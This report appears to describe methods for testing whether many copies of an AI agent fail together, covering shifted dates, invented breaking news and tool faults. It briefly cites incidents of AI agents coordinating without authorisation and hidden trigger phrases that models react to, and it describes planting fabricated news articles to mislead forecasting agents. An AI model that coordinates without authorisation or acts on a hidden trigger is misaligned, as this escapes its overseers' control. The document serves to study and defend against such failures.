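*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) distinguishes two ways in which many agents could start misbehaving together. The first is "agent-agent spread", or contagion, in which ideas or behaviours pass from one agent to another. The second is "environment-agent spread", or a common shock, in which many agents meet the same feature of a shared environment. Anderson's examples of shared environments are an AI company's code repository and a very common website. If either contained a trigger for bad behaviour, such as a hidden phrase that a model had learned to react to, many instances could misbehave together, and a single event would do far more damage than people expect.

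Anderson's argument draws on recent incidents in which groups of AI agents coordinated without authorisation. He calls his claims about the main incident "somewhat speculative" because many details are unclear and outside investigations are continuing. He also notes that the agents may already have been misbehaving when they began to influence one another, which makes the strength of the contagion hard to judge. He writes that failures through the environmental route have many possible explanations, and that the right one affects how much they would correlate across instances and across different models. His argument is therefore a good reason to put shared content on the list, but it can't be used to estimate the share of copies reached.

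The distinction matters partly because contagion becomes more frequent as a fleet grows, while the payments team's switch to cents becomes no more likely. Suppose each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of writing a wrong figure into notes that all the others read. This happens on about one day in 1,000 with ten copies, and on nearly one day in ten with 1,000 copies.

The remedies also differ. Giving each copy its own notes prevents the wrong figure from spreading but doesn't fix the problem with the cents. The list should therefore record who can write each piece of shared content. A wrong figure is a common shock if a member of staff enters it and contagion if a copy does, although the copies that read it may fail in the same way in both cases.

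One event can also affect copies both directly and through other copies. After the switch to cents, a copy might write "amounts are in dollars" in the shared notes, misleading other copies that would have read the new tool description correctly. Withholding the notes from a few copies during a test helps separate the two effects. If those copies fail as often as the rest, the notes probably didn't cause the failures.

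The formulas for the intraclass correlation assumed no contagion between copies. If copies influence one another, there will be more joint failures than the shared state explains, and a tester who ignores contagion will attribute them all to the state.

### What the list leaves out

Past incidents can supply rows for the list, but the known ones are a selected sample. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu bases its Wuhan entry on three reports. The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* pairs an AI-generated summary with press articles. Both depend on somebody noticing an incident and publishing an account of it. Driverless cars blocking a main road are likely to be filmed, whereas a company that underpays a thousand refunds may correct them quietly. A list built from such databases will therefore overrepresent visible events.

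Incident records also don't give frequencies. Estimating how often a robotaxi fleet stops requires knowing how many fleets were running and how many days passed without an incident, and the databases include only the days with incidents. An operator's own logs are better for this because they cover both, but they may go back only a year or two.

The hardest events to include are the ones nobody has thought of. Starting from what the copies share, rather than from past disasters, helps. For each shared tool, file, service and supplier, the people writing the list can ask what would happen if it vanished, changed or returned wrong answers. This would have produced the row for the refund tool even if nobody had foreseen a change of currency unit. It won't find a dependency that nobody knows about, such as two payment services renting servers in the same building.

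Operators can roughly estimate how many events the list is missing by recording when each one was added and checking every new fleet-wide failure against the list as it stood before the failure. If half of last year's failures came from events that weren't on the list, next year's list is probably missing many too.

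## Testing a new date and breaking news

Dates are easier to test than news, which the tester has to invent or wait for.

### Moving the clock

Testing a new date starts with finding every place where a date reaches the agent. One is the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. Many open models come with a chat template, code that formats each request, and the template often inserts today's date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined six such models in *The Date You Didn't Set* and found that five take the date from the clock of the machine they run on. The sixth, Llama 3.1, uses July 26, 2024 unless the operator supplies another date.

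Companies that host models may also add a date where neither the user nor the tester can see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 for the date through OpenRouter, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. The model gave the current date, although its own template doesn't include one. A tester can ask any agent for the date before starting.

Agents also get dates from tool outputs, customer records, file modification times, search results and the time stamps on earlier messages. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents look something up again when an earlier tool result has probably gone stale. Even with time stamps, no model scored above 65% for matching human judgement, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. So it's worth varying the age of earlier tool results as well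 as the date.

The tester next shifts all of these dates together, so that the agent sees one consistent day, to check for failures on a particular day. The tester then shifts one date alone to check for failures when the sources disagree, for example by leaving last year's date in the instructions while the order records show this year's. If a hosted model's provider adds the real date, only the second test may be possible, because the tester can't change that date. Testing one consistent new date then requires running a model on the tester's own machines or waiting for that day.

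The tester also has to update the correct answers when the clock changes. If a customer bought a kettle on May 20, 2026 and the shop allows returns for 30 days, a copy should accept the return on June 17. It should refuse the same order if the clock is set to January 1, 2027, but an old answer key would score that refusal as a failure. The tester can recompute the answer or move the purchase date by the same number of days. Recomputing is safer, because a shifted date can still fall on a different side of a month end or leap day.

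The test should run the same tasks with the same number of copies on every date. Otherwise, a date may look bad only because its tasks were harder.

### A bad date inside a good average

Suppose a shop refunds faulty goods for one year after purchase. To check a claim, each copy asks a date tool for the same day last year. The tester runs 50 copies on each of 12 dates, with the same 50 claims each time, using a model whose training data end in January 2026. The results are invented:

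| Date | Reason for including it | Failures out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2025 | Ordinary day before the training cutoff | 1 |
| June 17, 2026 | Ordinary day after the cutoff | 1 |
| June 18, 2026 | The next day, for comparison | 1 |
| December 31, 2026 | Year end | 1 |
| January 1, 2027 | New year | 1 |
| February 28, 2027 | End of February, no leap day | 1 |
| March 1, 2027 | Day after | 1 |
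| September 14, 2027 | Ordinary day long after the cutoff | 1 |
| February 28, 2028 | Day before a leap day | 1 |
| February 29, 2028 | Leap day | 45 |
| March 1, 2028 | Day after a leap day | 1 |
| December 31, 2028 | 366th day of the year | 1 |

On leap day, the tool looks for February 29, 2027, which doesn't exist, and returns an error. Most copies take the error to mean the purchase is too old, so they refuse the claim.

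The pooled failure rate is 56 out of 600, or 9.3%. An agent that failed four or five claims on every date would have the same rate, but there would be no day when the whole shop stopped paying out.

The intraclass correlation in the table is about 0.70, but it falls to about 0.03 when the tester weights the leap day by its real frequency of one day in 1,461. The leap-day row is more useful to an operator than either number because it shows that, unless someone fixes the tool, about nine copies in ten will refuse valid claims on February 29, 2028.

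With 50 copies, small differences between dates could easily be due to chance. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%, while 45 failures imply a rate of 78% or more.

### The Zune players

On December 31, 2008, 30-gigabyte models of Microsoft's Zune music player stopped working. Microsoft's *Advisory* (2008) attributed the failure to a bug in how the internal clock driver handled leap years, and said that other Zune models were unaffected. The Los Angeles Times' *Surviving Z2K* (2009) reported that an estimated one million players froze.

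Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* explains how the player's code calculated the year. It started with the number of days since the beginning of 1980 and subtracted one year at a time while more than 365 days were left. For a leap year, it subtracted 366 days, but only if more than 366 were left. On the last day of 2008, exactly 366 were left, so the loop kept running without subtracting anything. The loop could finish the next day, and players restarted once their batteries had run down and their owners had recharged them.

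The model dated from 2006, so this was its first December 31 in a leap year. Testing on ordinary days would never have triggered the bug, however many players or days the testers used, but setting one player's clock forward to that date would have triggered it at once. A test on February 29 would also have missed it, which is why the table above includes December 31, 2028.

The Zune was a simple case because identical code given the same input fails on every device. Copies of a language model may do better, since a few might detect a problem with the date and work around it.

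### Cursor's wrong year

In February 2026, the coding tool Cursor was giving its agents the wrong year. *Today is the Wrong Year* (Datahenge, 2026), a thread on the company's forum, reported that an agent had the date as Monday, February 9, 2025. The weekday was right for 2026. Cursor's staff confirmed that the background information sent to agents contained 2025 instead of 2026. One user noticed the error when an agent put 2025 in a new licence file.

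Users reported the error on Linux, macOS and Windows, and one confirmed that their computer's clock was right, so the fault was probably not on their machines. Nobody seems to have published a count of the affected agents.

Cursor released a fix, but a user still saw 2025 on March 10, according to *Incorrect year in agent context (user_info shows 2025 instead of 2026)* (2026). Staff suggested telling the agent the year in the prompt. In the earlier thread, a staff member later called the problem "quite baked into the model itself" and said that system prompt changes had had mixed results.

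Cursor may have sent the wrong year, the model may have written 2025 despite receiving the right one, or both faults may have been present. Changing one date at a time can distinguish these faults. The tester logs the full prompt, checks that every date in it is in 2026, and asks for a licence file. If the file is dated 2025, the model is at fault. If it is dated 2026, the tester changes only the background date to 2025 and counts how many copies of the model then write 2025. A wrong background date could affect agents built on any model, whereas a model's tendency to write 2025 would affect only copies of that model.

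### When the date should not matter

The Zune and Cursor failures both involved work that depended on the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the date also affects answers unrelated to it. They gave nine open models tasks from six datasets: three multiple-choice sets (MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge), GSM8K maths problems, HumanEval programming tasks, and translations from English into German, Finnish and Czech. They set the date in the system prompt to each day of 2024 and kept everything else fixed, so repeated runs on the same date gave identical answers.

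For each model and dataset, they measured the gap between its best and worst dates:

| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Maths | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Programming | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Translation | 1.5 to 1.9 BLEU, depending on the language | 2.8 BLEU |

(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

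These gaps are large enough to change a model ranking. With the date set to June 26, 2024, Qwen3-Next ranked first on MMLU and the larger GPT-OSS model ranked second. With the date set to June 27, they swapped places, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rose from fifth to third.

However, the gap between the best and worst of 366 dates exaggerates how much accuracy typically varies from day to day. For the smaller Llama 3.1 on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of its average accuracy, or roughly half a percentage point at an accuracy of about 67%. A fleet with that much variation between days would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.0001.

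The large maths gaps may also be based on few problems. Eight of the nine match multiples of 1/132 to the last printed digit, which suggests that the runs used about 132 problems rather than all 1,319 in the dataset. If so, the 14-point gap comes from 19 problems.

The results are reassuring for a fleet doing work like this. The year 2024 included both a February 29 and a 366th day, yet no model's accuracy on any dataset fell more than about 14 points below its level on its best date. There was also no sign of a date that was bad for every model. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two models on the same multiple-choice questions, a date moved both models' accuracy in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

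But they deliberately left out the tasks where a date is most likely to cause mass failure. They had a language model check whether any question depended on the date, and it found none that did. The tested models also used no tools and read no records. An agent could pass this test on all 366 dates and still refuse every warranty claim on a leap day.

Small changes in the average score can also hide larger changes in individual answers. Zahran and colleagues ran six models on four benchmarks under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of test items switched between right and wrong, but the score moved by only 2.3 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of items, about as many as switched when the number of questions processed at once was changed. Since some answers will change between any two dates, a tester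 can use pairs of ordinary days as a baseline and count a special date as bad only if it does much worse than they would suggest.

In the formula for p(x, s), most of this variation is in the interaction ab(x, s) and little is in the state effect b(s). It hardly affects a fleet whose copies all do different jobs. But if a thousand copies answer the same question on the same day, they may all switch from right to wrong together, particularly when the operator has turned off random sampling. The risk is greatest for questions the model is unsure about. On MMLU, the smaller Llama 3.1 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% when the answer stayed the same all year, and 42% when it changed with the date.

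### Fixing the date, and when not to

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, and otherwise fixing and reporting it. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing, logging and reporting it. This is good advice for comparing models, because otherwise a model tested on Tuesday gets a different prompt from one tested on Monday. But none of the 11 evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues audited fixes the date by default. In the Open LLM Leaderboard's records for one Llama model, the prompts contained the template's fallback date of July 2024, although the run took place that September.

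A test of shared risk needs to vary the date. Fixing it at June 17, 2026 would give the warranty agent a failure rate of 2% and leave the leap day untested. Removing the date would change the task, because a copy can't apply a one-year limit without the current date. It may infer the year from its training data, and other copies of the same model will probably infer the same year.

The two kinds of test can share most of their setup. An evaluator can fix the date for the published score, then run the same tasks across a list of dates and report the results for each date separately. The evaluator should record the full prompt in both runs so that anyone investigating a bad result can check what date the copies saw.

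### Four chatbots and the capture of Maduro

The United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked four AI chatbots about it. According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, but ChatGPT replied that Maduro had not been captured, and Perplexity said that credible reporting didn't support the question's premise.

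Wired described the wrong answers as expected behaviour, because a model's training data don't cover events after a cutoff date. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they suspect that the system is inconsistent about when it searches. Chatbot companies use automated routing to select which questions need a search, and they don't disclose how it works. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used fewer computing resources.

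The January 5 answer may also have been correct because OpenAI had changed the system since the first test. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the failure and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem".

With one question per system, the test can't settle this or show how many copies would have failed. One wrong answer in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate from 2.5% to 100%. Nearly every ChatGPT user who asked that morning may have gotten the same denial, or a slightly different wording might have triggered a search. The test does illustrate a shared failure that a fixed set of old questions couldn't reveal, because those questions predate the event.

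### Inserting news into a frozen index

A tester can measure such failures by building a small search index, freezing it, and adding news about an invented event. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, used this design to test whether a fake article can mislead AI forecasting systems. They collected two weeks of real news for each of several periods, removed passages that revealed later outcomes, and froze the collections. They then compared forecasts with and without one added article. The method would work equally well for a harmless announcement.

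They did this in two ways. In one, they gave the article directly to the system. In the other, they added it to the collection and let the system search as usual. A tester needs both because a copy can misread the news or never find it. For the product recall on the refund fleet's list, suppose 48 of 50 copies handle the refund correctly when given the recall notice, but only 27 do when they have to find it themselves. Most of the failures then come from the search, and an instruction to check for recalls may fix them.

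The share of copies that find an article depends on how they search. On the same set of stock-market questions, a system that searched once found the article in 17% of runs, while two systems that ran many searches found it in 88% and 90%. In a fleet of agents, the copies that search most thoroughly are the most likely to pick up both news of a real recall and a false report.

A tester can imitate a bigger story by planting several articles. Zhang and Stadie found that adding reworded copies made little difference. Using eight versions instead of one raised the share of runs that found any of them from 21% to 28%, while using four articles that approached the event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%. For the recall, a tester could write a company notice, a news report, a regulator's page and a customer's forum post.

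Their controls are also worth copying. When they repeated stock forecasts without a new article, 17% of the forecasts that had opposed the fake article's direction switched to it by chance, compared with 82% when the system was given the fake article. To measure the effect of any new document, they also inserted genuine articles that the system hadn't read. These changed 22% of decisions, while the fake ones changed 64%. A third control used questions about companies that no article mentioned.

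The copies may detect that the news is planted. When Zhang and Stadie showed models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the fake articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. News from after a model's training cutoff looks doubtful whether or not it's true. A copy that treats a planted recall notice as fake may well do the same with a real one, so the tester should count this as a possible failure in deployment as well as a flaw in the test.

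In a common shock, every copy sees the same event. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) instead generates a false article for each query, puts it at the top of the first search results for one run, and removes it before the next. This keeps runs independent, which is sensible when measuring how easily one agent is misled. A fleet test would keep one set of articles in place for all 50 copies and compare those copies with 50 others that use the index without the articles.

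### Searching the past

Using a live search engine with a date filter takes less work than freezing an index, but the filter lets later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that 33.2% of the pages returned by Google and 34.5% of those returned by DuckDuckGo contained information from after the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives several reasons: sites update pages without changing the publication date, old articles appear beside current sidebars and comments, and the search engine may use newer information to rank old pages. The paper suggests keeping a dated index for each period.

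*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes several defences for testers who use live search: filtering results by date, having a language model check the remaining results for later information, limiting the dates that other tools can return, and blocking the sites that publish the answers. These defences matter for date tests as well as news tests. If the clock is set to March 2025 and a search returns a page from 2026, the tester has accidentally created a mismatch and may blame the date for a failure that the leaked page caused.

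Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, varied only the cutoff date of an agent's search tool. The agent had to fill in missing words in the abstracts of papers about scientific breakthroughs published since 2000. It could search Google with a cutoff three years before the paper's publication, at publication, or three years after. With the earliest cutoff, a perfectly filtered search couldn't return the paper. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and compared each completed abstract with the original.

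Results varied with the cutoff, but less for the more capable models. When a search returned little of use, the agent relied on what the model had learned in training. In a second experiment, the agent could choose among search tools that each covered one year. Telling it to reason step by step about the choice raised GPT-4-turbo's similarity score on 2015 papers from 0.78 to 0.86, but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.79 to 0.61.

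This shows that the date of a single tool can affect an agent's work, which is a good reason to shift that date separately. It is weaker evidence about fleets, because the score measures average similarity between texts rather than counting failures. The models had also probably seen many of the papers in training, and the search relied on Google's date filter, which may have let some later pages through. The same design would be more useful for measuring shared failure if it used a frozen index and a task with a clear right answer, such as whether a product is under recall on a given day.

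### Testing on real days

The alternative is to run the same tests repeatedly as real events happen. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a real-time audit of six chatbots on current BBC news, with 12,600 responses. This kind of test is very realistic because the stories appear on real sites, at real speed, with conflicting reports that a tester might not think to invent. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The audit counts this as an error, but a constructed test could have ensured there was only one right answer to find.

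Testers also can't reorder or repeat real days. If they miss the first hours after an event, they can't go back to them, and they can't run a live test on the next leap day until 2028.

The main weakness is that other things change at the same time. A provider may update the model, its hidden instructions or its rules for when to search without announcing it. If copies do worse on the day of a recall, something else may be the cause. If they recover the next day, someone may have patched the system, as OpenAI apparently did after the Maduro question. Periodic re-testing, which the Princeton researchers recommend, can detect such changes, but identifying their cause requires further controls.

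Using a fixed model version helps. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested one dated version of GPT-5.1 on each day from December 3 to 9, 2025, and its accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points. They ran each dataset twice a day and got identical scores both times, so they concluded that the changing date had caused the variation. Identical scores on the same day rule out random variation between those runs, but the provider could still have changed its hidden instructions or hardware overnight. A tester can rule this out completely only by running the model on their own machines. When Zahran and colleagues kept the date and the set-up fixed, their reruns matched character for character.

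Control tasks use the same model, tools and services, but the event should not affect them, so they can partly separate its effect from other problems that day. Suppose that on ordinary days 2 of 50 copies fail at refunds for the kettle and 2 of 50 fail at address changes. On the day the maker recalls the kettle, 30 fail at refunds and 12 at address changes. Something other than the recall probably caused the 10 extra address-change failures. If that problem affected both kinds of task equally, it also caused about 10 of the 28 extra refund failures, and the recall caused the other 18 or so.

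A constructed test largely avoids the problem, because the tester can run copies of the agent with and without the news during the same hour, so an update would affect both groups. The same idea works on a real day if the tester saves the search index every night. When a big story breaks, half the copies search the current index and half search yesterday's, with the same model and at the same time. The difference between the groups shows the effect of the new pages. However, if the provider has already added the story to the model's hidden instructions, both groups will receive it.

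## Testing a changed tool or service with the same fault for every copy

A tester can simulate a changed tool by placing a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls through and alters some replies, for example by returning an error or renaming a field. Engineers call this *fault injection*. Several research groups now use it on agents, but they usually draw the faults separately for each run, which measures how well one agent handles occasional faults. To find out how many copies would fail together after a change, a tester needs to give every copy in a group of runs the same fault, called a *shared fault*.

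### How researchers inject faults now

Rabanser and colleagues inject seven kinds of fault into tool calls. Timeouts make up 30% of them, server errors 25%, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests) 20% and network errors 15%. The remaining 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty replies. Each call has a 20% chance of a fault, independently of every other call. The injecting program then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees only about 2% of its calls fail. In a fleet of 1,000 copies, about 21 would see any given call fail, whereas in a real outage all of them would.

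The robustness score is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 on the airline tasks and high on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues call this a ceiling effect and say that the faults they tested cover only a small part of what agents encounter in deployment.

They also tested format changes. In the airline tasks, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the reply arrives inside an extra wrapper. All runs use the same preset, so this is closer to a shared fault. But the preset combines these changes into a single altered state, so the test can't show how much failure rates vary from one change to another. Scores were again near the maximum.

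In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran both as a ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures. At the fault setting used, each tool call had a 17.5% chance of a timeout, rate limit, partial reply, changed format or stale data. Copies don't share faults here either, because the program draws a new random number for every call. Gupta reports that, across all 1,280 runs, faults reduced reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10.0% for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

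In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents after editing the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools. Each edit removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something wrong, which gave 12 kinds of edit. A language model wrote one edit of each kind for each of 50 tasks. Of these tasks, 25 came from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work such as banking and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across many software applications. Ten models attempted every task once without an edit and once with each of the 12. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%.

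Xu and colleagues wrote the edits in advance, so all ten models were tested on the same ones. But they ran each model on each edit only once, and every task had its own edits, so the test never gave the same fault to multiple copies of one model. A single failed run can't show whether 5% or 95% of copies would fail.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) makes the random seed for each fault depend on the task, the trial and the step, among other things, "preventing all tasks from sharing identical fault patterns". Varying the faults this way is sensible for estimating an average. A tester who wants shared faults could reuse most of the code with a seed that depends only on the group of runs. The fault should also attach to a particular tool instead of a step number, because copies reach the same tool at different steps.

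### Twenty faults with the same average

Suppose there are 20 equally likely faults and two agents that fail only when a fault is present. Agent A fails 10% of the time under each fault. Agent B always fails under two of the faults and never fails under the other 18.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate with a fault | 10% | 10% |
| Robustness score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 when each run draws its own fault | 0.43 | 0.43 |
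| Copies lost out of 1,000 when all meet the same fault | About 100 under every fault | None under 18 faults, all 1,000 under two |

When each run draws its own fault, each agent has a one-in-ten chance of failing a run, independently of the other runs. A log of only successes and failures therefore cannot distinguish the two agents, however long it is, but a log that also names the fault in each run can. In 400 runs, each fault comes up about 20 times. A fails about two runs under each fault, while B's roughly 40 failures all come under the same two faults.

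B isn't necessarily the worse choice. If its developer can fix those two faults, B won't fail under any of the 20. A's failures have no such pattern, so they may be harder to remove, but an operator can plan for losing 100 copies at a time.

### Giving a block of copies the same fault

The alternative is to choose one fault, apply it to every copy in a block of runs, and repeat with other faults. Every block should use the same tasks, as in the date tests, and at least one block should have no fault. The copies in a block don't have to run at the same moment, because the tester controls the fault. Running all the blocks close together in time, in a random order, makes it less likely that a provider's update affects some blocks more than others.

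In this invented test of the refund agent, 50 copies handle the same 50 refund requests in every block:

| Fault given to all 50 copies | Failures |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Refund tool takes 30 seconds to reply | 1 |
| "order_id" becomes "orderId" | 1 |
| Refund tool fails twice, then works | 2 |
| Amounts switch to cents, with an updated tool description | 4 |
| Payment service stays down | 9 |
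| Order records are a day out of date | 14 |
| Amounts switch to cents, with the old tool description | 47 |

The pooled failure rate with a fault is 78 out of 350, or 22%, and the robustness score is 0.79. An operator couldn't tell from either number that one ordinary software release could make 94% of refunds go wrong. The report should therefore give the failure rate in each block and the spread between blocks, and name the worst block.

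The spread needs a small correction because the shares would differ a little by chance even if every fault were equally harmful. The estimated variance between blocks is the variance of the block shares minus the average of p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where p is the share of copies that failed in a block and n is the number of copies in it. The correction hardly matters in the table, where the standard deviation between the seven faults is about 33 percentage points with or without it. With ten copies per block, though, chance alone would give agent A's shares a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, even though its true failure rate is the same under every fault.

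This spread describes the seven faults the tester chose. An estimate for deployment has to weight them by frequency, as with the leap day.

A tester should also repeat the worst block with a different version of the same fault. Forty-seven failures might depend on a detail of the simulated tool, such as the wording of its confirmation message. If another plausible wording produces only five failures, the wording matters, and the first result is weaker evidence about unit changes in general.

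### Severity, duration, recovery and notice

A severe fault can be easy for a copy to notice. A refund of 54 cents for a $54 order looks odd to anyone who reads the receipt, while a refund that is 20% too small may go unnoticed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) includes these harder-to-notice faults, in which a tool call succeeds but returns a number that is off by 20% to 60%, or a list with one item missing.

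Faults that produce no error message seem to cause agents more trouble, and a test that uses only error messages would miss most of it. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 12 faults. Average scores ranged from 8.6 to 10 out of 10 when a tool failed to run properly, but from 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an edited task after succeeding at the original. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its instructions or tools.

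A fault that vanishes on the second attempt tests little more than whether the agent retries, so a fault's duration matters. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They sorted failure reports from 1,774 public projects into permanent faults (which recur until someone fixes them), transient faults (which soon pass) and intermittent faults (which come and go). They then injected faults in the same proportions, so 91% were permanent. The average task score for two open models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

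That is a far bigger loss than the Princeton researchers found with faults that mostly disappeared on retry. How long the faults lasted probably explains part of the difference, although the models, tasks and scoring also differed. Iannillo and colleagues warn that public bug reports overrepresent faults that are easy to reproduce, and they treat their mix of faults as a stress test. However, permanent faults are the right model for a shared tool change, because a copy that retries the refund tool after the switch to cents will reach the same new tool.

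Outages end, so the tester has to decide when the service comes back. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout, network error or locked database succeeds half the time, so some copies get through while others don't. In a real outage, every retry fails until the service returns, and then nearly all succeed, so setting one recovery time for the whole block is more realistic. If the payment service returns after ten minutes, copies that stop trying after one minute will all fail, and copies that try again after 15 minutes will all succeed. Running the block with recovery times of 30 seconds, ten minutes and several hours would show where the fleet switches from success to failure.

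The tester should also check the records after the service recovers. A payment request that timed out may still have gone through, so a copy that retried it may have paid the customer twice.

The last choice is whether to tell the copies about the change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a real case in GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents manage code repositories. If an agent creates a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public, while version 1.4 makes it private. Suppose a fleet relies on the private default, and the operator rolls back to version 1.3 because of an unrelated bug. Every copy that leaves out the visibility setting will then publish its code.

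The copies don't always get an updated description when a tool changes. The same paper reports that version 0.22.2 of the database tool DBHub changes data even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejects the identical call. Comparing the tools' descriptions doesn't reveal such differences. Agents can also keep using an old description after the tool has changed. It is therefore worth running one block with the new description, one with the old, and one with an announcement in the agent's instructions. In the invented results, updating the description cut the failures from 47 to 4, so the easiest remedy is to update descriptions whenever tools change.

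When the copies receive no notice, the tester should record whether they could have discovered the fault anyway. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though only one agent saw information that contradicted the error. A careful copy could notice the problem if the refund tool's receipt shows "$0.54", but no copy could if it shows only "refund complete". In the second case, the block still gives a fair estimate of how many refunds would go wrong, but the remedy is to change the receipt, because switching to a better model wouldn't help.

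*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) comes close to testing shared changes. It runs agents on successive versions of 123 MCP servers. A language model wrote the new versions, imitating human developers, because real old versions often no longer worked. Running many copies of an agent on each version, and reporting each version's results separately, would make this a test with shared faults.

### Regrouping existing logs

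A company that already injects faults can start with its existing logs. It notes which fault occurred in each run and counts failures separately for each type of fault. Runs with several faults are best set aside, since nobody can tell which fault caused the failure.

Gupta's results by fault type show what this looks like. With 80 runs for each type, the pass rates correspond to these counts:

| Faults used | Failures out of 80 |
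|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 1 |
| Partial replies only | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 |
| Rate limits only | 5 |

The counts are weak evidence for Gupta's conclusion that rate limits are the most harmful. If timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, a split at least as uneven as one against five would still occur about one time in five. The counts justify running a larger block with rate limits, but not much more.

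Grouping by type of edit reveals a wider gap in Xu and colleagues' results for the model Hunyuan-3-High. Their 67 edits to its tools reduced its success rate by about 10 percentage points overall. The 19 edits that put a false statement in a tool's description reduced it by 21.1 points, while the 19 that removed a tool reduced it by 5.3. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still runs and produces no error. The numbers are small here too, since a loss of 21.1 points in 19 runs is four successes and a loss of 5.3 points is one.

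The logs should also show whether the fault reached the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, faults that removed a tool took effect in 71% of runs, and faults that changed a tool's format took effect in 74%. The paper excludes the runs in which the fault had no effect. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, the fault never occurred in 12.2% of the runs that should have had one, and excluding those runs raises the loss in task score from 60% to 67%.

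For a fleet, it is useful to know the failure rate both among the copies that met the fault and among all copies. Suppose 30 of 50 copies call the refund tool after a change and 27 of those fail. The first rate is 90%, which measures how badly copies handle the fault. The second is 54%, which measures how much of the work would go wrong.

Regrouping logged runs by type of fault can't replace a block of runs in which every copy meets the same fault. Two runs labeled "changed format" may have involved different fields in different tools, so a type with a moderate average may include one change that makes every copy fail and several that cause no failures. The logs can still help a tester decide which faults to try first.

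### Failures that come from the test

If no copy fails under any fault, the faults may have been too easy. The tester should check that they reached the copies and lasted beyond the first retry, then add faults that are harder to notice. Making a fault worse until the agent breaks gives little information about deployment if no tool would ever produce that fault. If the copies handled a realistic fault properly, zero failures is a good result.

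When all 50 copies fail, the agent may have a serious shared weakness, or the test may be broken. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually faulty. A shared-fault test is meant to detect the same pattern, so it needs a way to distinguish a shared weakness from a broken test.

One way to check the grader is to write a reference solution for each fault, a short script that does the job correctly under the changed conditions, and confirm that the grader accepts it. If a refund tool switches from dollars to cents, the correct call for a $54 refund contains 5400. A grader that still checks for 54 would fail the copies that handled the change correctly and pass those that missed it.

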